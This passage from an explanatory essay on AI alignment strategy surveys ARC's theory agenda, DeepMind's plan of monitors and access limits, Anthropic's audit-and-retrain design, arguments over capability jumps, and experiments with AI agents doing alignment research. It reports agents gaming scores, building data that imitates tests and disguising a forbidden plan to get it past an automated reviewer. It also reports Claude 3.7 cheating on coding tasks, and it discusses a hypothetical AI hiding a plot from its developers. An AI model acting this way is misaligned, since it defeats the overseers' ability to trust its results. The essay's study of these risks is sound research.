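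Christiano compared the problem to a malicious compressed file that makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes when opened. Careless programming may well allow this, but good programmers can prevent it whatever turns out to be true about compression. The comparison makes it plausible that a solution exists, but it is weaker evidence that people can find one, because programmers write the code that opens a file, whereas nobody writes the contents of a trained network.

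His other argument is that researchers in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He concedes that "plausible story" is much vaguer than the usual terms of those fields. But cryptography also began with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret, and exact definitions came later.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, came to doubt its present programme because some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model (*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, 2025). For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and ARC has to accept such facts without further explanation. But if ARC also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a plain fact about the data, its explanation could fail to show that a model was deceptive. Matolcsi saw no workable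 way to decide which facts to accept without explanation, or to avoid wasting effort on explaining unimportant details.

In a 2026 reply, ARC said its position had changed and that it now aims to explain everything the network computes, accepting without explanation only facts about the outside data. Those facts should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The revised goal is clearer but also more ambitious, as ARC acknowledges, and nobody has tested the approach on a trained network of any size. Matolcsi answered that he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

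*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that ARC does not fully understand how to turn a network's structure into a useful explanation in any non-trivial case. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

### Whether theory will arrive in time

Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. His earlier estimate of 25–50% is consistent with this because it was for a strategy that looks right on paper, with no deadline.

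He argues that it is not too late for theory. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects that slowing development would gain months or years, not decades. Work done beforehand would then be especially valuable, because immediate emergencies would take up much of the available human attention and AI systems might still be poor at conceptual research. He also doubts that waiting would teach researchers much, because he expects the dangerous models to be more intelligent versions of present ones, with no conceptual surprises. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

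These are good reasons for some people to work on the problem now, which is all Christiano claims. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding. Although the finished method would not depend on how fast capabilities grow, the research needed to produce it does. A takeoff that began next year would leave ARC less time for that research, however well its estimates might eventually keep up with growing models.

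The method would also have to be ready before developers trained the model they were worried about. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does when run. If a network's weights could hide a harmful algorithm in this way, analysing the finished network might be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it. Developers who already had a powerful model they distrusted might have to train another one under observation.

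## Methods that can be applied to current systems at any time

Somebody may train a dangerous model before the Alignment Research Center finishes its theory. An anytime approach is a set of safety measures that developers could put in place quickly whenever they need them. The term comes from Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, in which Shah and colleagues choose methods partly by when they will be ready. They grant that some theoretical work could give stronger guarantees but doubt it will arrive in time. They prefer methods that fit into how companies already train and run models, even if those methods have "rough edges".

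The plan has two lines of defence. The first is to train an aligned model. Developers use AI help to judge the model's answers, then search for unusual situations in which it behaves badly and add them to its training. In the second, developers assume that this has failed and treat the model like an employee they do not trust. They limit which files and tools it can reach, keep logs and monitor its work. A fast automatic monitor checks everything and refers the most suspicious cases to slower, more capable monitors.

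Developers can apply simple versions of most of these measures to current models. But the plan is a research agenda, and parts of it were far from ready in 2025, notably interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The plan covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

### Timelines, acceleration and continuity

The plan rests on several assumptions about how AI will develop, and three of them concern speed.

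The first is that nobody knows when such systems will arrive, and that 2030 is plausible. Forecasters have a poor record. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Shah and colleagues also cite Armstrong and Sotala's (2015) review of 95 predictions, which found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. A developer therefore needs measures it could use at short notice. Samuel Albanie, who wrote much of the plan's section on assumptions, told Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the company also keeps some slower research going, because late arrival is plausible too.

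The second assumption is that automated research might set off the feedback loop described earlier, in which case AI systems would have to do more of the safety work.

The third is approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues think that if developers went in one step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that could replace all human labour, they would very probably have overlooked some major problem. Without such jumps, developers can test their methods on each generation and find out which of their beliefs were wrong. They also do not yet need a method that works on arbitrarily capable systems, only one that can handle the abilities that the next few increases in scale could plausibly bring.

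The plan limits how far capability can rise for a given increase in inputs, but not how far it can rise in a given time. Suppose a set of safety measures stays adequate until the inputs to AI have grown fourfold. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, so at that pace the measures would last about a year. If automated research made the inputs grow fourfold every month, which would also satisfy approximate continuity, the same measures would last a month.

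Filan asked how people could keep up in the second case. He suggested that Google DeepMind's staff might just manage if new measures were due every three days, but not if they were due every day and a half. Albanie answered that developers would continually estimate how much further they could safely go. They would check more and more often, with AI systems doing much of the work. If developers could not show that the next stage was safe, progress would have to stop. He thinks it highly plausible that showing this would become the bottleneck.

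This answer is coherent, but the plan then depends on a company being willing to stop just when its systems are improving fastest. Continuity ensures that there is something to test before each step, but someone still has to take the time to test it.

### How large a surprise the plan can absorb

Shah and colleagues do not need progress to be perfectly predictable. They can accept sudden improvements that meet three conditions:

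1. **Not too large.** A model does not go from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step.
2. **Not too frequent.** Surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
3. **Not too general.** The improvement affects a narrow ability and does not happen across the board.

The condition on size refers to reliability because the harms at issue require complex plans. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at half of such steps completes the plan about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A leap in per-step reliability from 0% to 50% would therefore be alarming but, unlike a leap from 0% to 99%, would leave developers room to respond. Real steps are not independent, and a model that can retry failed steps needs less reliability,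 so the margin may be smaller than these figures suggest.

Frequency matters because a company can stop its other work to deal with one unexpected ability, but not with a new one every month. The condition on generality assumes that a model's weaker abilities limit what it can do with a stronger one. If a model suddenly became excellent at finding flaws in software but remained poor at long-term planning, its poor planning would limit the damage it could do on its own, though a person with bad intentions could still do the planning for it.

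In footnote 9, Shah and colleagues concede that drastic enough acceleration also counts as a jump, even if the curve has no break. They measure this acceleration against compute, research effort and data, not time. Suppose a model's success rate at a dangerous task climbs smoothly from 5% to 95% while training compute rises by 10%. Developers who test their models each time compute doubles will see only the low rate and then the high one. Whether progress is continuous enough therefore depends partly on how often they test.

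The footnote does not cover acceleration in calendar time, which could still be too fast for the correction loop. Shah and colleagues reply that a change that looks abrupt in calendar time would look less abrupt relative to the amount of thinking, much of it done by AI, that had gone into preparing for it. This reply holds only if safety research, including the part done by humans, speeds up as much as capability research.

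### What the plan gives up

The plan relies on continuity, so unlike the worst-case methods, it does not aim to work on every plausible network. Shah and colleagues think overseers have enough advantages to supervise a system moderately more capable than themselves, but perhaps not a superintelligence. They leave superintelligence to later research, which they expect AI systems to speed up.

They also leave out work that might take many years, such as agent foundations, the scientific study of deep learning and the use of formal methods. They consider this work worth investing in, but think a company's main safety plan should not wait for it. This is reasonable for one company, but if every developer reasoned this way and the quick methods failed, there would be little to fall back on.

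Under the plan, developers should work on a risk now if anyone can foresee how the ability it requires would arise. Otherwise, it is better to wait for more evidence, because a defence is easier to design when developers know what they are defending against. Waiting is safe only if there is some warning before the ability arises.

Goal drift is one of the risks that Shah and colleagues (2025) postpone. A model that reasons at length while in use might revise its basic concepts and come to pursue different goals from those it had after training. They judged that models were much too weak at this kind of learning for goal drift to be a concern yet, citing the ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well a system picks up new tasks and are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. They advised developers to keep monitoring this ability.

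The evidence developers can offer for a model's safety is also limited. In 2025 they could argue that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, but Shah and colleagues warned that this argument might soon stop applying. After that, developers would have to argue that their monitoring would catch a harmful action in time. They were still far from understanding a model fully enough to base a safety argument on that understanding.

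### Catching a misaligned model and training it again

*Putting up Bumpers* (Anthropic, 2025) proposes a second design, which relies less on getting alignment right the first time. Its premise is that developers may be able to catch and fix misalignment even if they do not know how to prevent it.

Developers fine-tune a pretrained model to be helpful and honest. At several points they audit it with many methods at once, such as examining its internal computations, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and prompting it in ways that take it out of its usual assistant role. If they find a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. Once no warning signs remain, they release the model and keep monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears after release, they go back to looking for the cause.

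In an early example, Anthropic reports that its tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed the model cheating on programming tasks, and that changes to the fine-tuning partly corrected this.

The proposal depends on the claims that the process will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds and that a model that passes is then very likely to be aligned. No single check is reliable enough, but Anthropic expects that about half a dozen good ones together would be, because a model would have to evade all of them at once.

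If six independent checks each catch half of all misaligned models, only one in 64 of those models passes all six. But how much developers can trust a model that passes also depends on how often their training produces a misaligned one. The table assumes that aligned models always pass and that each attempt is independent of the others.

| Share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
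|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 12% |
| 99% | 39 | 61% |

A long run of failures is therefore a bad sign, even if the last model looks perfect. In practice, developers would learn from each attempt, which could make the next model better aligned but could also select for misaligned models that the checks miss. Anthropic acknowledges this danger. It thinks excellent versions of all the checks might withstand thousands of rounds, while a developer with only two or three checks could pass a misaligned model by chance after a handful. If shared blind spots meant that the six checks caught only as much as two independent ones, the figure in the first row would rise from 1.5% to 20%.

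Developers can test their checks for misalignment by asking a separate team, which knows all the checks, to build a misaligned model that passes them. If the team succeeds, the checks need improvement. If it fails, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because the team can try very few of the possible kinds of misaligned model.

This process takes time, because each return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning may discard much of an expensive training run. Anthropic admits that alignment may be "enormously slow and expensive", and that competitors and regulators would then have to give developers enough time. If every round took two months, nine attempts would take a year and a half. A ten-year takeoff would leave room for that, but in a one-year takeoff the developers would still be repairing a model that others had long overtaken.

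The proposal is also meant only for systems up to about the level of human experts, whose work people can still spot-check. A system far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. Anthropic hopes that by the time such systems exist, aligned expert-level systems will be helping with the research. A jump past the expert level would skip the stage at which the checks work best.

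### The evidence on jumps up to 2025

Both designs therefore need capability to rise without large jumps. Shah and colleagues first support this assumption with the history of technology. Grace and colleagues (2021) searched for cases in which some measure of a technology suddenly advanced by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. They found several, but few enough, given how widely they searched, that the base rate appears low. When thousands of people work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems. If total progress is the sum of a hundred equal contributions, doubling one of them adds only 1%. If the parts all depend on one another, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks.

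Tests of language models give more direct evidence of continuity. Owen (2024) found that broad benchmarks, which average over many tasks, were predictable to within 20 percentage points when compute rose tenfold. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models trained with a twentieth of the compute. Ruan and colleagues (2024) combined eight common benchmarks and found a general factor that improved smoothly while compute grew 100,000-fold. But an error of 20 points is not small, since a developer who expected a score of 50% might see 70%.

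Performance on single tasks is less predictable. Researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and small ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small models' scores. On most tasks with reported emergence, the sudden gain was no more than 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy rose from chance to more than 90%. Two of these were GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on the Hindsight Neglect test. In both, training compute had increased by about a factor of ten or more, and developers rarely take such a large step.

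Some emergence may be due to the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right:

| Accuracy on each symbol | Share of whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a score counts an answer as correct only when every symbol is right, it may appear to jump while the accuracy per symbol improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that most reported cases of emergence in one large collection of tasks used such scores or multiple-choice questions, and that other measures gave smoother curves.

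Shah and colleagues do not put much weight on this explanation, because the all-or-nothing result is often what matters in practice. A program written to break into a computer either works or doesn't, and it helps defenders little to learn afterwards that accuracy per symbol had been rising steadily. Researchers may also find a measure that rises smoothly only once they know which ability has emerged.

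Another weakness is that most of these studies varied only model size. Better prompts, tools and additional training can, at little cost, make a model more capable. If someone outside the company discovers such a method, users may suddenly get more out of a model that the company tested without it.

### A steep rise on one test in 2026

Some results from 2026 look like a strong counterexample. ARC-AGI-3 (no connection with the Alignment Research Center) is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the launch.

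The Epoch Capabilities Index shows nothing comparable. It draws on more than 40 benchmarks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 458*. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. This is close to the trend since September 2024 of about 14 points a year.

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 does not refute approximate continuity, because it shows progress over time, not progress relative to inputs such as compute and research effort. Both inputs grew between March and September, and developers could target this kind of puzzle once the test was public. Companies have not published how much they spent doing so. Approximate continuity implies that a large, concentrated effort can produce a large gain, but the same gain from a slightly bigger training run would be a jump.

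The scores also depend on the software around the model. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation also measured 99.9% for it with different software, which managed the model's context in a way OpenAI had designed. The change of software thus added 37 points, a kind of surprise that studies of model size alone would miss. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models, and by that measure the July result was an intermediate step.

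The rise still matters beyond puzzles because the test measures how quickly a system learns something new, which is useful for many tasks. Shah and colleagues postponed work on goal drift because systems were weak at this kind of learning. A high score on puzzles is a good reason to take up that work now, though it does not show that a model's goals drift.

The steady index doesn't prove continuity either. It also plots capability against time, and an average over many tests can hide a sudden change in a few of them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds a list of achievements from the same years more informative than the lines on the graph. In 2023 a model passed the bar exam. AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later. A steady rise in an index can take a system past the threshold for doing something very important.

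### Yudkowsky and Christiano on thresholds

These points are central to the written exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will precede an extremely powerful one, but he denies that the weaker AI's effects will be only slightly smaller. He gives three main reasons.

He first argues that a small change in design can produce a large change in ability. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of their effect on the world. He also argues that circumstances can have thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95% of a plot from its developers would wait to act until it could hide all of it.

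His third reason is feedback, which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the one before, and grows if it is 1.001 times the size. These multipliers differ by only 0.2%, but after 10,000 generations the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try hard to make every AI system useful. He expects surprises mainly where people have invested little. DeepMind could leap ahead at Go because few others had spent much on it, but he expects the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI transforms the world. Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. He argues that a small evolutionary change made a brain far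 more general, so such changes exist, and AI developers may find one too.

Christiano also expects AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, then perhaps to double it again after six months and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into a year. So although he is considered a gradualist, he allows for very fast growth, as long as each stage grows out of the one before. He accepts that takeoff could be abrupt if people refused to use AI for research, or were unable to, and then suddenly started, because the inputs themselves would jump.

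Yudkowsky's three reasons each pose a different problem for the anytime approach. Shah and colleagues accept that feedback could drastically accelerate capability growth in calendar time, but they deny that it would cause a jump relative to inputs. The chimpanzee argument is an objection to continuity in inputs, and they can answer it only with base rates and the record of AI so far. The argument about concealment would hold even if capability rose smoothly, because the model's behaviour changes when its opportunities do. In that case, continuity helps only if developers can detect the concealed intention before the model has an opportunity to act on it, as Anthropic's audits are meant to do.

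Events since 2021 support Christiano on one point. He predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Coding systems have since improved over many generations, and Anthropic's engineers now merge several times as much code as in 2024. But Yudkowsky had said he would not be surprised by useful precursors, so their existence does not show what will happen at the thresholds he describes.

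### Byrnes's argument for a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the chimpanzee argument more specific. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of learning algorithm will. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit into the genome and has barely changed since people lived on the savannah, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets.

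Byrnes thinks that once researchers find the algorithm, they will need very little hardware or further research to make it powerful. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system with human-level ability, and that it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one far more capable than people. Ninety researchers could do 30 person-years of work in four months. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes the same progress would take millions of person-years.

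This would be a jump in the strict sense, and it would not require AI to improve itself. Anytime measures would work poorly. Byrnes expects nobody to deploy the new systems before they are overwhelmingly powerful, so users could not discover their faults. He also expects them to be much more prone to deception than language models, so years of successful audits of language models might be weak evidence about the new systems.

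The algorithm may still be undiscovered, even with so much money at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but he gives examples of ideas that came later than they could have, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and a proof might still turn out to be simple.

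Readers raised other objections in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. One pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, perform about as well, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the whole family of methods might share a limit. A third saw no reason to expect a new paradigm within ten years if language models failed, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm. The reply was that experiments have become cheap, since a training run with roughly as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years. The third reader thought cheap experiments alone should not put the chance of a new paradigm within a decade above about 25%.

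Byrnes says his figures are guesses, and one reader complained that he supports his most controversial claims only by intuition. The brain shows that a very efficient learning algorithm is possible, but researchers might still reach it gradually, through years of weaker versions that partly work and attract attention.

Shah and colleagues expect the current AI paradigm to last at least until about 2030, because companies have invested heavily in it and no rival shows similar promise. If progress within it stalled, they argue, their plan would fail fairly harmlessly, because the dangers would recede as well. If a new paradigm replaced it, many of their measures would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach.

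Albanie and his colleagues might not count a switch to algorithms modelled on the brain as a new paradigm. They define the current paradigm loosely, as learning and search that use growing amounts of computation, and Albanie told Filan that even abandoning transformers would not end it. A brain-like algorithm would still learn, so by their definition it might be a new technique within the current paradigm. They consider such a technique unlikely to cause a jump in capabilities but do not rule it out. Developers who wait for an announced change of paradigm before rethinking their methods could therefore act too late. If Byrnes is right that little research is needed, developers would have only months to notice the change, and alignment work for the new systems would have to exist beforehand, as the solve-first approach demands.

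## Using AI systems to do alignment research

If a new kind of AI could become dangerous within months, human researchers would have little time to work out how to align it. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work, might get much more done in that time. Anthropic considers it increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

Suppose the next generation of AI takes 4,000 labour-years of capability research, and making it safe takes 1,000 labour-years of alignment research. If 800 people work on capabilities and 200 on alignment, both jobs take five years. If AI makes everyone 50 times as productive, both take about five weeks, and the alignment work is still done on time. But if AI makes capability researchers 50 times as productive and alignment researchers only 10 times, the new system is ready after about five weeks, with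 the alignment work one-fifth done. In this example, whether the alignment work is done on time depends less on calendar speed than on whether AI helps alignment researchers as much as it helps capability researchers.

For alignment to keep up in this way, four things have to be true:

1. AI becomes good at alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use.
2. It does the research honestly, or developers catch it when it does not.
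3. Companies give it enough computing power, which they could also spend on capabilities.
4. People can tell good results from bad ones.

None of these conditions is stated in terms of calendar time, but a jump in capability could prevent the first from being met. If AI went in one step from a poor research assistant to a system beyond human control, there would be no period when it was both useful and safe to use.

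### A nearer goal than aligned superintelligence

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith writes that he often asked how hard it would be for humans alone to work out how to align a superintelligence, and that he now thinks this was the wrong question. He proposes the nearer goal of building an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

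Building an alignment MVP cannot be harder than aligning a superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP. It may well be easier, since people might be able to align a system about as capable as their best researchers but not a superintelligence. They could then use that system to help align a superintelligence. Carlsmith points out that nobody expects humans to build a superintelligence without AI help either.

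At this stage, people could keep control of the research by checking the work as the AI produces it and stepping in only when they find a problem. Full hand-off, in which humans no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research, is a later and riskier step.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts, partly because such an AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the AI might not have to solve the problem until long after it escapes. An AI that was excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at research could do great harm before it was much use to alignment researchers.

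Using AI systems for alignment research may also face mundane obstacles. Alignment is a young field, so there are few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. AI systems are usually best at the tasks developers have worked hard to make them good at, and somebody would have to do that tedious work for alignment.

### Checking the work and checking the worker

Most of Carlsmith's essay is about how people could tell whether an AI's research is good. He gives the example of a new textbook on string theory. A reader can judge its accuracy by examining the contents, which he calls output-focused evaluation, or by finding out who wrote it and how, which he calls process-focused evaluation.

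When scientists assess a colleague's paper, they rely on their own reading of it and on good reason to think that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to think this about an AI whose training rewarded it for impressing people, so the same paper needs closer examination if such an AI wrote it.

AI assistance can help people examine outputs, as in debate, but it may not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of people with no training in physics could assess a new result in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces. He is somewhat reassured that an alignment MVP only has to match top experts, so its work should be easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

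Evaluating the process means predicting how an AI that behaves well on tasks people can check will behave on tasks they can't. Researchers can study its behaviour in many situations and examine its internal computations. They could also train an AI to imitate one trusted researcher and, if the imitation were good enough, rely on it for questions they could not check themselves. Nobody knows whether this would work, and any one researcher may have written too little to train on.

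How much people can learn from the output depends on the kind of research:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | They measure the score | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Experimental science | They test its predictions with further experiments | Explaining what part of a neural network does |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether a plan for aligning a superintelligence is sound |

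Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Their record on conceptual questions is much poorer. A mistaken theory in physics usually makes a false prediction eventually, but a mistaken argument about superintelligence may make no prediction that anyone can test until somebody builds a superintelligence. Philosophers still disagree about very old questions, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Training an AI to match top experts on conceptual work would therefore require somebody to decide which experts are right.

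Reviewers can misjudge ideas even in a field where experiments are possible. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by AI agents, describes tests in which judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. After experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the tests provide little evidence about the quality of AI ideas now. But they show that experts can change their opinion of an idea when they see results, which conceptual research often lacks.

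Carlsmith would therefore start by automating experimental work. AI systems could run large numbers of tests on debate, interpretability and ways of detecting deception. Better tools for judging AI would make it safer to use AI for conceptual questions. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP doesn't require major conceptual advances first. But he accepts that judging whether such a system is safe is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

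Companies have commercial reasons to solve some of these problems, since they also need to know whether an AI's business plan or cancer research is any good. In a fast takeoff, these solutions might come too late, because AI could automate AI research before the other sciences, and most of the time for alignment work would then be gone.

### The labour available in two months

The number of AI researchers could be enormous. In the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagined a company with almost perfectly aligned AI systems that outperform top human experts in most digital research. The commenter guessed that these systems would supply about three million labour-years of work per year, with each copy working about 50 times as fast as a person. If the company spent 20% of this on alignment and 80% on capabilities, then in two months it would get

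3,000,000 × 0.20 × 2/12 = 100,000 labour-years of alignment research.

The commenter's estimate of 100,000 labour-years in two months is about what 12,000 people could do in a little over eight years. The commenter called the error bars very wide, but the conclusion does not need a precise figure, since even a tenth of the estimate would be 10,000 labour-years. The commenter thought a company in this position would probably be fine unless takeoff was very fast, alignment was very difficult, or alignment research needed a great deal of computing power.

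Labour-years are a poor measure of progress when work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a project needs a year of thinking and then a two-month trial that nobody can speed up. AI systems working at 50 times human speed would finish the thinking in about a week, but the project would still take two months and a week. That is about six times as fast as before, but too slow for a two-month deadline. If the trial fails, testing a second idea takes another two months, however many researchers there are.

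Computing power for experiments is a further limit. In two months, 500 human researchers do about 83 labour-years of work. If 100,000 AI labour-years had to share the same computing power, each would get about 1/1,200 as much as a human labour-year gets now. The commenter acknowledged that compute per labour-year would be quite limited, but noted that purely theoretical work could continue for a very long time without it. However, people find theoretical work the hardest kind to check.

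Checking the work could take more labour than people can supply. If a person needed one day to review the output of each AI labour-year, the company would need about 2,400 full-time reviewers for those two months. It could use AI reviewers instead, but would then have to trust them.

The estimate avoids that last problem by assuming the AI systems are aligned well enough to try hard even on questions nobody can check. Another participant objected that this assumes much of what is in dispute, and that methods that work on current models might fail on autonomous AI researchers. The first commenter did not claim such alignment was assured, and estimated a roughly 40% chance that systems this capable would secretly work against their developers by default. A critic in the same discussion agreed that slower progress would give safety measures a better chance, but was pessimistic about making the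 necessary scientific breakthroughs in that time.

### Experiments in which AI researchers had a score to raise

The best results so far come from problems with a numerical measure of success. In the Anthropic study of weak-to-strong generalisation, AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for people. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked for a total of 800 hours. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour for each agent.

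The agents had found their methods using data on which chatbot answers people prefer. Wen's team then tried the best method on mathematics, where it recovered 94% of the gap, and programming, where it recovered 47%. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming results worse. The production test in which the gains vanished used only one of the leading methods, on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. It also expects that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

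Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a broader research task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour and receive a score. The agents could not train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

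The score measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on a given test:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before training) / (best possible score − score before training)

If a model's score on test b rises from 40% to 70%, and 100% is the maximum, the method has closed half of the gap. The agents had three to five such tests for each fault. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, rather than the 40% an ordinary average would give, so agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

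The agents improved the models on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But in comparisons using the complete set-up for flattery, the agents closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. But being able to try that many methods is a real advantage of the agents,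 which cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started with a human idea as in 30 runs in which they chose their own direction.

The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others made training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. The figure includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

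Another trial is closer to what developers would need in a takeoff. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the stronger model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 had optimised directly for the audit score, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training. The models were also only two index points apart, less than half of the 4.5 points that correspond to one doubling of software efficiency in the earlier worked example.

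These studies show that AI can do useful alignment research once people have named a fault and built good tests for it, but they cannot show that AI would find a fault nobody has thought of. The choice of tests also mattered a great deal, because the agents' improvements did not carry over to other tests when they had only one to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new faults from those of earlier generations, but for now people have to supply the targets.

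They also warn that alignment research may speed up less than capability research, because some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Five agents that each need an hour or so per attempt can test 150 methods in two days. If each attempt took three days, the same agents would need three months.

### Experiments with open-ended questions

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on research tasks that had no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials that used the central questions of two papers human researchers had written but not yet published. One paper was about the personalities language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. Because the findings were not public, the agents could not look them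 up.

Each agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with six days, $3,000 of AI usage and separate computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the trials, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

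The agents failed at deciding what to do next. They tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results, and settled for narrower claims. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. When automated reviewers repeatedly judged their papers not good enough, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

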